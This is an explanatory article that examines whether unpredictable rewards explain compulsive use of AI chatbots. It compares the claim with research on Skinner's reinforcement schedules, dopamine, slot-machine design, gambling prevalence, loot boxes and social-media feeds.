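# Intermittent rewards and compulsive use of AI chatbots, compared with gambling and social media

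## How unpredictable rewards keep behaviour going

An AI chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help with a wide range of tasks, while companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Many people use chatbots without trouble, but some use them compulsively. Compulsive use is use that a person repeatedly fails to limit even though it conflicts with their aims or harms them, for example by interfering with their work, studies or relationships.

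A common explanation compares chatbots to slot machines. Users keep sending messages without knowing whether the next reply will be brilliant or useless, much as players keep pressing the button without knowing whether the next press will pay. M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yun drew this comparison in a paper that Iyer (2025) summarises in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*.

The comparison explains compulsive chatbot use only if three things are true. First, chatbot replies must reward the user only some of the time, and the user must be unable to predict when. Second, the unpredictability itself must strengthen the habit, so that a chatbot that often disappointed people would have a stronger hold on them than one that always pleased them. Third, the result must be compulsive use, not just heavy use. Behavioural psychologists have studied parts of this since the 1930s, mostly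 in hungry rats and pigeons. Some of their results are striking, but they are too narrow to support the whole comparison.

### Reinforcement and its schedules

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely. Positive reinforcement adds something pleasant, as when a joke gets a laugh and the person tells another. Negative reinforcement removes something unpleasant, as when a painkiller ends a headache and the person takes one sooner the next time. It is different from punishment, which makes behaviour less likely. A chatbot could reinforce behaviour in either way, by amusing someone or by easing their loneliness.

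Reinforcement is continuous when every instance of a behaviour brings a reward, and intermittent when only some do. Extinction is the fading of a behaviour once it no longer brings any reward. B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who did most to build this field, started using intermittent reinforcement when he was running out of food pellets, which he made himself for his rats. Carl Cheney tells the story in a foreword to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Ferster and Skinner's book on the main experiments. One Saturday afternoon, Skinner asked himself why every press of the bar had to bring a pellet. He began to reward only the first press after each minute had passed, and to his amazement the rats pressed more.

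A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. The four classic schedules differ in whether rewards depend on the number of responses (ratio) or the time elapsed (interval), and in whether that number or time stays the same (fixed) or changes unpredictably around an average (variable). The response patterns in the table follow a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Schedules of Reinforcement and Response Patterns*.

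| Schedule | What earns the reward | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every nth response, for example every 60th | Fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | A response after a number that changes unpredictably around an average | Fast and steady, hardly any pauses |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time since the last reward | Slow at first, then faster as the time runs out |
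| Variable interval | The first response after a time that changes unpredictably around an average | Moderate and steady |

Working faster brings the next reward sooner on a ratio schedule, but mostly doesn't on an interval schedule. Lumen Learning, a publisher of course material, gives checking Facebook as its example of a variable-interval schedule. The example makes sense because checking more often doesn't make friends post sooner. A reward can therefore be unpredictable without following the ratio schedule of a slot machine.

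Skinner's magazine article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957) described the variable ratio as "the heart of all gambling devices and systems". Strictly, a slot machine uses a closely related schedule, the random ratio, in which every play has the same chance of winning whatever happened before. For the pigeons, the number of pecks required for each reward came from a shuffled list. On one schedule with an average of 360 pecks, the list ran from 1 to 720, so after 719 unrewarded pecks the next one was certain to be rewarded. A random ratio has no such maximum. If one play in ten wins on average, the chance of losing twenty in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and the twenty-first play still has a one-in-ten chance of winning. Makers of gambling machines add many other features to this schedule.

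### What the pigeons did

Ferster and Skinner kept most of their pigeons at about 80 per cent of normal weight to keep them hungry, and put them one at a time into a box with a disc on the wall. A peck at the disc could bring up a tray of grain for a few seconds. The equipment recorded about a quarter of a billion responses over some 70,000 hours, but each schedule of rewards was usually tested on only two birds. Ferster and Skinner judged the results by eye, from the slope of a pen line that rose one step with each response, and their book contains no statistics.

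One bird on a variable-ratio schedule that rewarded it after an average of 360 pecks kept up about 7 pecks a second for long stretches and reached 10 a second in bursts. In the next session, it stopped pecking for more than an hour. A second bird on the same schedule never sustained a high rate.

The effect of unpredictability is clearest when a variable requirement becomes fixed. Ferster and Skinner had been giving birds food after a varying number of pecks, averaging 360, and then required exactly 360 each time. Over the following sessions, the birds began to pause for long periods after each reward. In the last 70 minutes of the third session, one bird pecked only 250 times and left its final run unfinished. When the requirement became variable again, the longer pauses disappeared. The average number of pecks per reward had stayed the same throughout, so the birds must have paused because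 they could tell, just after eating, that no more food was near. An unpredictable requirement removes that natural stopping point. It does not explain the fast pecking itself, because fixed requirements also produce very fast pecking.

Ferster and Skinner also examined why ratio schedules produce such fast pecking. A bird that pecks faster on a ratio schedule also eats more often, so the frequent food might itself drive the pecking. To separate the effect of the schedule from that of frequent food, they linked pairs of boxes. Whenever the lead bird earned food on a variable ratio, the apparatus also set up food for its partner's next peck. Both birds therefore ate at practically the same times, but the partner was in effect on a variable-interval schedule, where pecking faster earned it no extra food.

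In one pair the result was clear at first. By the fourth session the lead bird was pecking 2 to 3 times a second overall and its partner slightly less than once. This result needs some care, though. After 29 sessions the lead bird was pecking in runs of about 75, at 3 a second, with pauses of one to two minutes between runs. Those figures work out to an overall rate of between 0.5 and 0.9 pecks a second, which is about what its partner was doing. The other pair did not repeat even the early difference. Its lead bird slowed down when the variable ratio began and at one point failed to complete a run of 1,980 pecks in four hours. On a second attempt the two birds pecked at roughly similar rates. (An ill bird had forced a late substitution in this pair, so the failure may owe something to the substitute's short training.)

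The popular account departs furthest from the original records on extinction, the decline of a behaviour after rewards stop. When food stopped after a variable-ratio schedule, Ferster and Skinner's birds kept pecking at full speed for a few thousand pecks, about 3,000 in one case and 5,000 in another, and then took longer and longer pauses. Ferster and Skinner called this "fairly rapid extinction" and contrasted it with the variable-interval schedule, after which one bird made 18,000 responses at a slowly falling rate. These records are poor support for the common claim, found for example in the online textbook chapter *Reinforcement schedules*, that the variable ratio produces the "greatest resistance to extinction of all schedules". They do not establish the opposite ranking either, because the birds had different histories and were not matched for comparison.

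Animals respond many more times after rewards stop if they were rewarded intermittently rather than every time, as Skinner reported in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*. In his most striking case, a pigeon pecked 73,000 times in four and a half hours after the food had stopped. The bird had previously been rewarded after every 900 pecks, a fixed and predictable ratio. Infrequent rewards can therefore make behaviour very hard to extinguish even when they are predictable.

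### Why partly rewarded behaviour lasts longer

Psychologists call this greater persistence the partial-reinforcement extinction effect and have studied it since the 1940s. It seems paradoxical, because a behaviour that was rewarded less often should be easier to give up.

The simplest mathematical account of learning makes the paradox sharper. Let V be an animal's estimate of the reward that an action brings, and let r be the reward it actually gets this time, 1 for food and 0 for none. After each try the estimate moves part of the way towards what happened:

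V ← V + α(r − V)

α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. With α = 0.2 and a starting estimate of V = 0, V rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488 if every action is rewarded, and reaches about 0.99 after twenty actions. If only a quarter of actions are rewarded, V eventually fluctuates around 0.25. From 0.25, a reward raises it by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, to 0.40, and a miss lowers it by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, to 0.20. Misses are three times as common as rewards but move the estimate a third as far, so on average the two cancel.

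Once the food stops, each miss leaves V at 80 per cent of what it was. If an animal quits when V drops below 0.1, the one that starts at 1 quits after eleven misses, and the partly rewarded one, which starts at 0.25, quits after five. Experimenters usually see the reverse, with the partly rewarded animal lasting longer. The rule still fails if each animal quits when V falls to a set fraction of its starting value, because both estimates lose a fifth at every miss and so both animals quit after the same number of misses. According to *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, researchers have always understood that this family of models, including its best-known member, the Rescorla-Wagner model, fails to explain the classic results on extinction and on the later recovery of extinguished behaviour.

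A better explanation is that the animal may be trying to detect whether conditions have changed. A run of misses is evidence of change only if such a run was unlikely before. If 20 per cent of actions were rewarded, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.8³ = 0.512, so a run like that is little reason to think anything has changed. If 95 per cent were rewarded, the probability is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000, and the animal has good reason to conclude that the food has run out. At the 20 per cent rate, it would need 41 misses in a row for equally strong evidence. On this view, persistence is a reasonable response to unpredictable rewards, and they have no special hold on the mind.

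*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* similarly states that partial reinforcement makes extinction harder to distinguish from training. It also describes a computer model that used the time since the last reward to infer which situation it was in. The model showed the partial-reinforcement effect even though it had no built-in preference for gambling.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* presents a closely related account, in which persistence is measured by the number of expected rewards that have failed to arrive. This makes Skinner's 73,000 pecks less surprising, because at 900 pecks a meal they come to about 81 missed meals. Another bird, trained on a schedule averaging 173 pecks a meal, made 5,000 pecks in extinction before its first abrupt pause, or about 29 missed meals. A pigeon used to getting food at every peck would miss that many meals in its first 29 pecks without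 food.

If the effect depends on the missing rewards, it should shrink or vanish when experimenters equalise the rate of reward over time. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports mouse experiments in which it vanished. Another group used a similar method and concluded that the effect survives. They compared a 24-second cue that always led to food with a 12-second cue that did so half the time, so both gave the same amount of food per second of cue. But their mice were already responding more to the reliable cue before extinction began, and responding to it never fell below responding to the other, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Whether the effect survives is therefore still unresolved. If it does depend on the rate of reward, some of the persistence that people attribute to unpredictable rewards is due to rewards being scarce.

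Extinction concerns what happens after rewards stop. This fits gambling fairly well, because a long losing streak is a period without rewards, and a player used to long gaps between wins has little reason to treat it as a sign to leave. It fits chatbots less well, because someone who cannot stop using a chatbot is usually still getting something from it. The partial-reinforcement effect might explain why such a person continues through a series of bad answers, but it does little to explain why they continue when the answers are good.

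### Dopamine, surprise and wanting

Research on the brain also supports the slot-machine comparison. Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in the journal *Science* that short bursts from dopamine cells in the midbrain signal the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, or r − V in the learning rule. When a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice, these cells fire in a burst. After a light has come before the juice many times, they burst at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then fails to come, their firing briefly drops below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

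Later work has largely supported this. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* recounts that cues for a likely reward evoke larger bursts than cues for the same reward when it is unlikely. An animal also learns nothing new from a reward it fully predicts, a principle that *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* traces to earlier work on conditioning.

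In the worked example where every action is rewarded, V approaches 1 and the error at each reward approaches zero. In the one where a quarter of actions are rewarded, each reward still produces an error of 0.75 and so remains surprising, however long the animal has been doing the task. Experimenters have observed a version of this directly. In *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release*, cutting the chance of a food pellet from 100% to 50% increased the dopamine release that followed the reward.

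Misses offset the dopamine bursts that unpredictable rewards produce, so those bursts do not show that unpredictability builds a stronger habit. When a reward comes 25 per cent of the time, each reward brings a prediction error of +0.75 and each miss an error of −0.25. There are three misses for every reward, so the average error is zero. A predictable reward still produces a burst, but it comes at the cue, where it is larger than any burst an uncertain cue evokes.

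People who connect dopamine with uncertainty usually have in mind a finding that Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Schultz published in 2003. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* describes the method. Two macaques were shown five pictures on a screen, each signalling a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of a 0.15 ml drop of juice two seconds later. The monkeys licked more in anticipation when juice was more likely, which showed that they had learned the odds. Their dopamine cells fired the familiar burst at the picture, but their activity also rose slowly during the two-second wait. This rise was steepest at 50 per cent and almost absent when the outcome was certain. The variance of an all-or-nothing reward, a statistical measure of its uncertainty, follows the same pattern. It is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the reward. That product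 is 0.25 at 50 per cent, 0.1875 at 25 per cent, and zero at 0 and 100 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether the climb signals uncertainty. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* interprets it instead as a result of averaging across trials. Dopamine cells fire slowly at rest, so they have more room to speed up than to slow down, and a positive error changes the recorded firing more than a negative error of the same size. When trials with and without juice are averaged, the increases and decreases therefore don't fully cancel. This leaves a slope that is steepest at even odds and can appear in the average even though no single trial contains it. The pellet experiment also fits poorly with the uncertainty account. The sustained dopamine release during the cue did not change when the odds fell from certain to even, but it disappeared when the animals had to press the lever before the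 cue came on, which suggests that it was related to preparing to act. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because one measured cell firing and the other measured dopamine release.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, have argued since the 1990s that the brain handles wanting, the drive to seek an experience, separately from liking, the pleasure it gives, and that dopamine produces the wanting rather than the pleasure. Their best-known evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats no longer went after food and would have starved without help, yet when sugar touched their tongues they made the same lip-licking movements as healthy rats, a sign that they still liked it. In Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so an addict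 craves the drug more and more without enjoying it more, and often while enjoying it less.

The theory matters for chatbots mainly because it suggests that users might report little pleasure from them and still feel a strong urge to keep using them. The evidence is strongest in rats and for drugs, and applying the theory to gambling, phones or conversation relies considerably on analogy.

### From hungry pigeons to people

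Another textbook source, Macmillan's *Variable ratio schedules of reinforcement*, equates the pigeon's schedule with the slot machine's and calls it "addicting to people and rats alike". None of the experiments above shows that the schedule is addictive. They measured how fast animals responded, how long they kept responding without food, and what their dopamine cells did. The macaques had nothing to decide or resist, because their actions did not affect whether the juice came. The pigeons were hungry, could get food in the box only by pecking one disc, and often earned most of the day's ration there, so their persistence was not obviously a failure of self-control. Skinner did write that animals will spend more energy working for food than the food returns, which is closer to what worries people about gamblers. But he then compared these animals to pathological gamblers without offering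 any experiment on gamblers to support the comparison.

Ferster and Skinner remarked that most reinforcement outside the laboratory is intermittent. *Reinforcement schedules*, the same textbook chapter that ranks the variable ratio highest for persistence, lists fishing, job hunting, sales commissions and asking people out on dates as examples of it. Few people do any of these compulsively, so an unpredictable reward is not enough to produce compulsion. It isn't required either, since smokers struggle to quit even though a cigarette delivers nicotine every time. Evidence that a chatbot's answers vary in quality would therefore not show that it is addictive, nor would evidence that it pleases its users almost every time show that it is safe.

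There is less direct evidence from people than confident textbook accounts suggest. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* reports that researchers have tested the partial-reinforcement effect mainly in animals. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites a slot-machine study in which frequent gamblers took longer than recreational gamblers to stop responding after rewards ended. Intermittent rewards may have made the frequent gamblers more persistent, but persistent people may also be more likely to become frequent gamblers. The researchers who ran the study called the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling sparse.

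Brain scan studies have a similar weakness. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* reports on people with gambling disorder who played a card game with good and bad decks. Dopamine release was greatest in players who chose the good decks moderately often, and lower in those who chose them almost always or almost never. This fits the idea that dopamine tracks uncertainty in problem gamblers. But the study compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether the dopamine response contributed to their gambling. A proper test of the slot-machine claim would hold the value of the rewards constant, vary only their predictability, and measure whether people who wanted to stop could.

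### The marks of a behavioural addiction

Such a test would need a standard for being unable to stop. Clinicians and researchers commonly use two. The British psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed that any behavioural addiction, whether to gambling, games or exercise, has six components. Salience means that the activity dominates a person's thinking even when they are doing something else. Mood modification means that they use it to lift their mood or to numb themselves. Tolerance means that they need more of it for the same effect, and withdrawal means that they feel bad when they cannot have it. Conflict is the damage to relationships, to work and to the person's own intentions. Relapse is the return to the old pattern after a period of control.

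The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, recognises only two behavioural addictions by name, gambling disorder and gaming disorder, and does not require tolerance or withdrawal for either. Diagnosis centres on three features: impaired control over the activity, such as when to start and how long to go on; giving it increasing priority over other interests and daily duties; and continuing or doing more of it despite harm. The pattern must cause marked distress or impairment, and clinicians normally look for it over about twelve months.

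The choice of standard matters in practice because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. Salience and mood modification are easy to find in anyone with an absorbing hobby, and critics of Griffiths's list have long objected that it can classify enthusiasm as illness. Impaired control and continuing despite harm are harder to satisfy and come closest to what compulsive use means. Neither standard includes how often or how predictably the activity rewards the person. Someone could meet every criterion with an activity that rewards them each time, or play a slot machine every week for years and meet none.

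Researchers have begun to apply such criteria to chatbots. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers checked users' online posts for six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found people who could not stop thinking about the chatbot or who became anxious when they tried to quit. However, AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of twelve studies on bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the evidence does not establish a distinct behavioural addiction.

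## What makes gambling machines habit-forming

The World Health Organization's manual has defined excessive gambling since 1977. Much of the research since then concerns electronic gambling machines, such as slot machines and video poker terminals. These machines pay out unpredictably, but several of their other features could also make them hard to stop playing.

A single play lasts a few seconds. The player chooses a stake and presses a button to spin the reels. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* that a random number generator inside the machine is already running through about 4.3 billion values, at roughly a thousand a second. The press selects the current value, which determines where the reels will stop, so the spinning only reveals the result. The machine plays music and flashes symbols after a win but is nearly silent after a loss, and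 a moment later the player can press again. Each press has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results, which makes this the random-ratio schedule described earlier.

Designers have combined that schedule with many other features. Harrigan and Dixon, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, used a freedom-of-information law to obtain the design documents of slot machines in Ontario. The features they describe include fast play, buttons that stop the reels, near misses, and "wins" that are really losses. They also found that identical-looking machines can pay back very different shares of the money staked, so a player cannot tell from the outside how expensive a machine is.

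### Speed and absorption

A twice-weekly lottery gives a player two results a week, while a machine that spins every five seconds can give 720 an hour. Faster play increases the average loss per hour even if speed has no psychological effect. The simulated machine used in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013) paid back 89.17 per cent of stakes, which is comparable to real machines in Ontario. At that payback rate, someone who bets 90 cents a spin at 720 spins an hour stakes $648 and loses about $70 an hour on average. At one spin every 15 seconds, the average loss falls to about $23 an hour.

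It is harder to establish whether speed also makes people want to keep playing. Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling on Psychological and Behavioural Factors*, reviewed eleven studies and found that gamblers generally prefer faster games and find them more exciting, especially if they have a gambling problem. In one Danish experiment, 15 pathological gamblers and 15 people without a gambling problem played a game with a two-second cycle. Nine of the pathological gamblers kept playing until the experimenters told them to stop, compared with one of the others. The difference is large, but both groups played at the same speed, so it does not show that speed kept them playing.

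Studies that compared speeds directly found weaker effects. In a Spanish laboratory, ten people in treatment for problem gambling played 56 games when results came after two seconds and 39 when they came after ten. In two other experiments, players of a faster game placed more bets but did not spend significantly more money. In the largest test, 779 gamblers in Australian venues used machines with a cycle of either 3.5 or 5 seconds. The slower cycle made no significant difference to how long people played, how many bets they placed or how much they lost, although capping bets at $1 did reduce losses. But the cycles differed by only 1.5 seconds, and a much slower game might still have an effect.

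Speed may appeal to regular players because it helps them stay absorbed in the game. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing machine gamblers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many told her that they played mainly to stay in "the zone", a state in which they stopped noticing time, their worries and other people, rather than to win. They valued winnings largely because the money bought more play. *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes the same state and attributes it to fast, continuous and seamless play.

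Other evidence fits these accounts. Griffiths watched adolescents in 33 British amusement arcades and saw regular players make up to 100 plays in ten minutes, apparently on "automatic pilot". They came out of it briefly when the machine offered a nudge, a chance to move a reel by hand. In one of the laboratory experiments, people playing five-second games underestimated how many they had played, compared with people playing 15-second games.

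A player who seeks absorption gets an almost continuous reward from a slot machine, even though it pays out money only intermittently and unpredictably. The absorption continues through wins and losses for as long as the spins keep coming. It also works partly by negative reinforcement, because it takes away stress or low mood. The evidence for this is mostly testimony and observation, so it cannot show how many players gamble this way.

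Interrupting the rhythm of play seems to affect some people. Harris and Griffiths report experiments in which a forced five-second pause between plays stopped problem gamblers from persisting longer than other players. The pause may have given them time to notice that they were losing, or it may just have made the game less fun. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Near misses and the feeling of control

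A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries followed by a lemon. In basketball, hitting the rim is a sign that a player's aim is improving, but on a slot machine, a win is no more likely after a near miss than after any other loss. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses might nonetheless reinforce play, at no cost to the machine's owner. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) explains that some machines also show near misses more often than chance would, by making the symbols next to a jackpot symbol come up more frequently.

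The best-known experiment on near misses, reported in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009), used a simple slot machine with two reels of six pictures each. On some trials the player chose a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer chose it. The right reel then spun, and the player won 50 pence if it stopped on the same picture. Players won on a sixth of trials. On a third of trials the picture stopped one place away, a near miss, and on the other half of trials it stopped further away.

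Forty volunteers rated each result. When they had chosen the picture themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than other losses but had a stronger wish to keep playing. This stronger wish came mainly from trials on which the winning picture stopped just past the line. When the computer had chosen the picture, near misses did not increase the wish to play. In a second group of 15 volunteers, brain scans showed that near misses activated parts of the striatum and insula that also responded to real wins. The insula response was stronger in people who scored higher on a questionnaire about mistaken gambling beliefs, such as being able to predict when a win is due.

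These results fit the separation of wanting from liking fairly well, since players enjoyed near misses less but wanted to play more. Clark and colleagues favour an explanation based on the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence a result that depends on chance. A player with this belief could see a near miss as a sign of growing skill. People place larger bets when they pick their own lottery ticket, and craps players throw the dice harder when they need a high number. In Clark's experiment, players rated their chances of winning higher when they had chosen the picture, although the odds were the same.

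Players can make the same mistake with a stop button. Stopping the reels feels like a test of timing, but the random number generator has already determined the result. Clark's finding makes it plausible that such a button increases the wish to play, but the evidence is indirect because his players chose a picture before the spin and did not stop the reels.

A greater wish to play is also different from playing more, and Pisklak and colleagues argue that the evidence that near misses prolong play is poor. The most cited study gave three groups near misses on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of plays and then removed all wins and near misses. The groups then made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more plays. Many writers have concluded that 30 per cent is the most effective rate, and the recent paper *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still presents it as established. But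 the spread within each group was larger than its average, which suggests that a few very persistent players may have produced the difference. In another well-known study, near misses did prolong play, but during the first phase a win had followed 75 per cent of them, so players had good reason to treat them as a sign that a win was likely, which they would not have in a casino.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments. They trained pigeons to peck for food, rewarding one peck in five on average, with three coloured lights serving as reels. The food then stopped, and either near misses or far misses replaced the wins. In a far miss, only the second and third lights matched the winning pattern. In the first experiment, eight birds averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 with far misses. In a second version with different colours, the averages were 678 and 573. Neither difference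 was statistically significant, and the two were in opposite directions.

In the next experiment, 296 students paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on one play in five. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Among the 178 students who kept playing, persistence did not differ significantly between near misses and far misses. Players gained an average of 3 cents a play over the first 300 plays, whereas real machines lose them money from the start.

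Pisklak's team also trained pigeons with a light that reliably signalled food, until the birds responded to the light itself. After the food stopped, showing the light did not make them keep pecking for longer. This suggests that extinction may be a poor way to detect whether any signal is reinforcing. If so, it weakens both the earlier studies that found a near-miss effect and Pisklak's own negative results. Near misses clearly affect how players feel, and 10 of the 11 skin conductance studies in Barton and colleagues' review found large responses to them, but it is still uncertain whether near misses keep people at the machine.

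### Losses presented as wins

Older slot machines had a single line on which the symbols had to match. Newer ones let players bet on many lines at once, so a player can win on one line and still lose money on the spin. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. For example, if a player bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines and one line pays 30, the player has lost 45 of the 75 credits bet, but the machine still plays its winning music and animates the symbols.

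The body can respond to a disguised loss as it does to a real win. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so tracks excitement. Novices responded equally strongly to disguised losses and real wins, and less to ordinary losses, according to a later summary in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*. Disguised losses can also distort memory. *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games* reports an experiment with 47 novices in which those who saw more disguised losses gave higher estimates of how often they had won.

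The 2013 experiment on sound measured this distortion. Its 96 participants, most of them recruited at the entrance to a gambling venue, played two blocks of 200 spins, one with sound and one without. Each block contained 144 ordinary losses, 28 disguised losses and 28 real wins. When participants later estimated how often they had won more than they bet, the average was 33 without sound and 36 with it, compared with the actual 28. Nearly three quarters of those who stated a preference chose the block with sound, and five people said they had won more in it, although both blocks paid the same.

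Sound therefore had a small but real effect on memory. Players who counted every disguised loss as a win would have answered 56. Most seem to have recognised many of these results as losses, or at least not to have remembered them as wins. When Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, replaced the cheerful sound after disguised losses with a negative one, players' pauses before the next spin became more like those after ordinary losses.

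Disguised losses make the machine seem to reward the player more often. In the sound experiment, the machine pays real wins on 14 per cent of spins, and adding disguised losses doubles the rate of apparent wins to 28 per cent. At those rates, the chance of ten spins in a row without an apparent win falls from about 22 per cent to about 4 per cent. This fits poorly with the idea that scarce rewards make gamblers persistent. Designers have made apparent wins more frequent, which suggests that steadier small rewards are also profitable.

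### Chasing losses

Chasing means gambling more to win back lost money. A player who is $50 down and stakes another $100 on a machine that pays back 89 per cent will, on average, end up about $61 down. But a lucky run sometimes recovers the money, and a player who mistakes near misses for growing skill has another reason to expect one.

Harris and Griffiths describe a theory in which people who are especially sensitive to losses can be slower to give up. A loss makes such a person feel bad, and another spin offers relief, so the person gambles to escape the distress that gambling caused. This is negative reinforcement again, and it can start without a win. A fast machine offers the next attempt within seconds, while someone who loses on a lottery may have to wait days. The theory is plausible, but Harris and Griffiths caution that most of the evidence linking fast games to disordered gambling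 is correlational.

### How common gambling disorder is

Most people who gamble do not develop a disorder. In *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*, Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024) combined 366 survey samples from 67 countries and territories and estimated that 46.2 per cent of adults had gambled in the past year and 1.4 per cent, or about 72 million people, had gambled problematically. The Lancet commission, which includes several of the same researchers, puts the number of adults with gambling disorder or problematic gambling at about 80 million. These figures depend on screening questionnaires rather than clinical diagnoses, and the adult surveys covered countries with only 41 per cent of the world's adults. Respondents may also be reluctant to admit to a gambling problem.

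The rate varies greatly between forms of gambling, as the estimates of Tran and colleagues show.

| Form of gambling | Adults using it who gamble problematically | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online casino or slots | 15.8% | 10.7–21.6% |
| Casino gambling | 10.0% | 6.0–14.7% |
| Electronic gambling machines | 8.1% | 5.5–11.1% |
| Instant lottery or instant-win games | 2.6% | 1.9–3.5% |
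| Lottery or raffle tickets | 2.0% | 1.4–2.7% |

People who already have a gambling problem tend to try many forms of gambling, and about 71 per cent of them also buy lottery or raffle tickets, so 15.8 per cent is not the chance that online slots will give someone a gambling problem. According to a review by Barton and colleagues, machines also seem to attract more people with depression than other forms of gambling do. The review does mention one finding that suggests the machines themselves contribute to the problem: machine gamblers sought treatment sooner after starting to gamble than other gamblers did.

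### Loot boxes

Some video games sell loot boxes, which are virtual packages with random contents. A player might pay for one and get a rare weapon or something worthless. Many of the same games also sell specific items directly. Comparing the two is useful because both cost real money but only the loot box is a gamble.

Zendle and Cairns surveyed 7,422 gamers for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018). Spending on loot boxes accounted for about 5.4 per cent of the variation in their problem-gambling scores, compared with 0.4 per cent for spending on other items. The respondents knew what the survey was about, which might have attracted people with strong views or bad experiences. Zendle and Cairns found almost the same link, at 5.1 per cent, in a second survey of 1,172 gamers who did not know its aim (*Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, 2019). A meta-analysis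 cited in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* puts the correlation at 0.26, which is small to moderate.

The dispute is over whether loot boxes teach young players to enjoy gambling or attract people who already have a gambling problem. Zendle and Cairns said that their first survey could not show which explanation was right. The studies in the review *Loot box engagement* could not show this either, because they all measured loot-box use and gambling at the same time, and some included too many people with gambling problems. Researchers can get closer to an answer by following gamers who do not yet gamble and seeing who starts. Even then, a taste for risk might explain why the same person first buys loot boxes and later gambles.

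### Separating the schedule from money and speed

Lottery tickets and slot machines both offer a fixed chance of winning on every play. Yet problematic gambling is about four times as common among machine players as among lottery players, and about eight times as common among people who use online casinos or slots. The fixed chance of winning therefore does not explain the gap by itself. The games differ in speed, but they also differ in the average number of plays per win and in the people who choose them, so speed cannot explain the whole gap either.

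The random-ratio schedule explains why a gambler, like the pigeons, never reaches a natural stopping point, and why wins stay surprising. The large difference between loot boxes and ordinary purchases is consistent with randomness itself attracting people, but it could equally reflect who buys loot boxes.

Much of the harm from gambling machines comes from losing money. A pigeon that pecks without getting food loses only some effort, but a gambler may lose the rent money and then have a reason to try to win it back. Fast play increases these losses and leaves little time to reconsider between them. It also helps produce the absorption that many regular players describe, which doesn't depend on winning. If a machine kept the same reward schedule and speed but took no money, people might still play it for hours, but they couldn't go into debt or chase their losses.

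## How likes, feeds and notifications shape social-media use

Social media resembles a gambling machine, except that users don't bet money. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that more than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day. People do several different things on social media, each with its own kind of reward, though many writers explain this use by unpredictable rewards.

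### Posting, scrolling and checking

| Activity | What the user does | The reward | What the user cannot predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | Publishes a photo, video or comment | Likes, replies and new followers | How many will come |
| Scrolling | Swipes to the next item in a feed | An item that amuses, informs or moves them | Whether the next item will be any good |
| Checking | Opens the app or looks at the phone | A message, or news of a like or follower | Whether anything new has arrived |

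Scrolling resembles a slot machine more than checking or posting does. Swiping faster brings the next good item sooner, as on a ratio schedule, and an endless feed has no natural stopping point. Checking, as in the earlier Facebook example, is closer to a variable-interval schedule. Posting on an active account fits neither schedule well, because nearly every post gets some likes. Reinforcement is almost continuous, and only the number of likes varies.

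Notifications can lead people to both likes and the feed. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) describes phone alerts about new followers that draw people back to an app while they are busy with something else. Someone who opens the app to see who liked a photo may then stay to scroll. Alerts also make checking more predictable, since a person who looks only when the phone buzzes nearly always finds something. People who keep checking without an alert face the most uncertainty about whether they will find anything.

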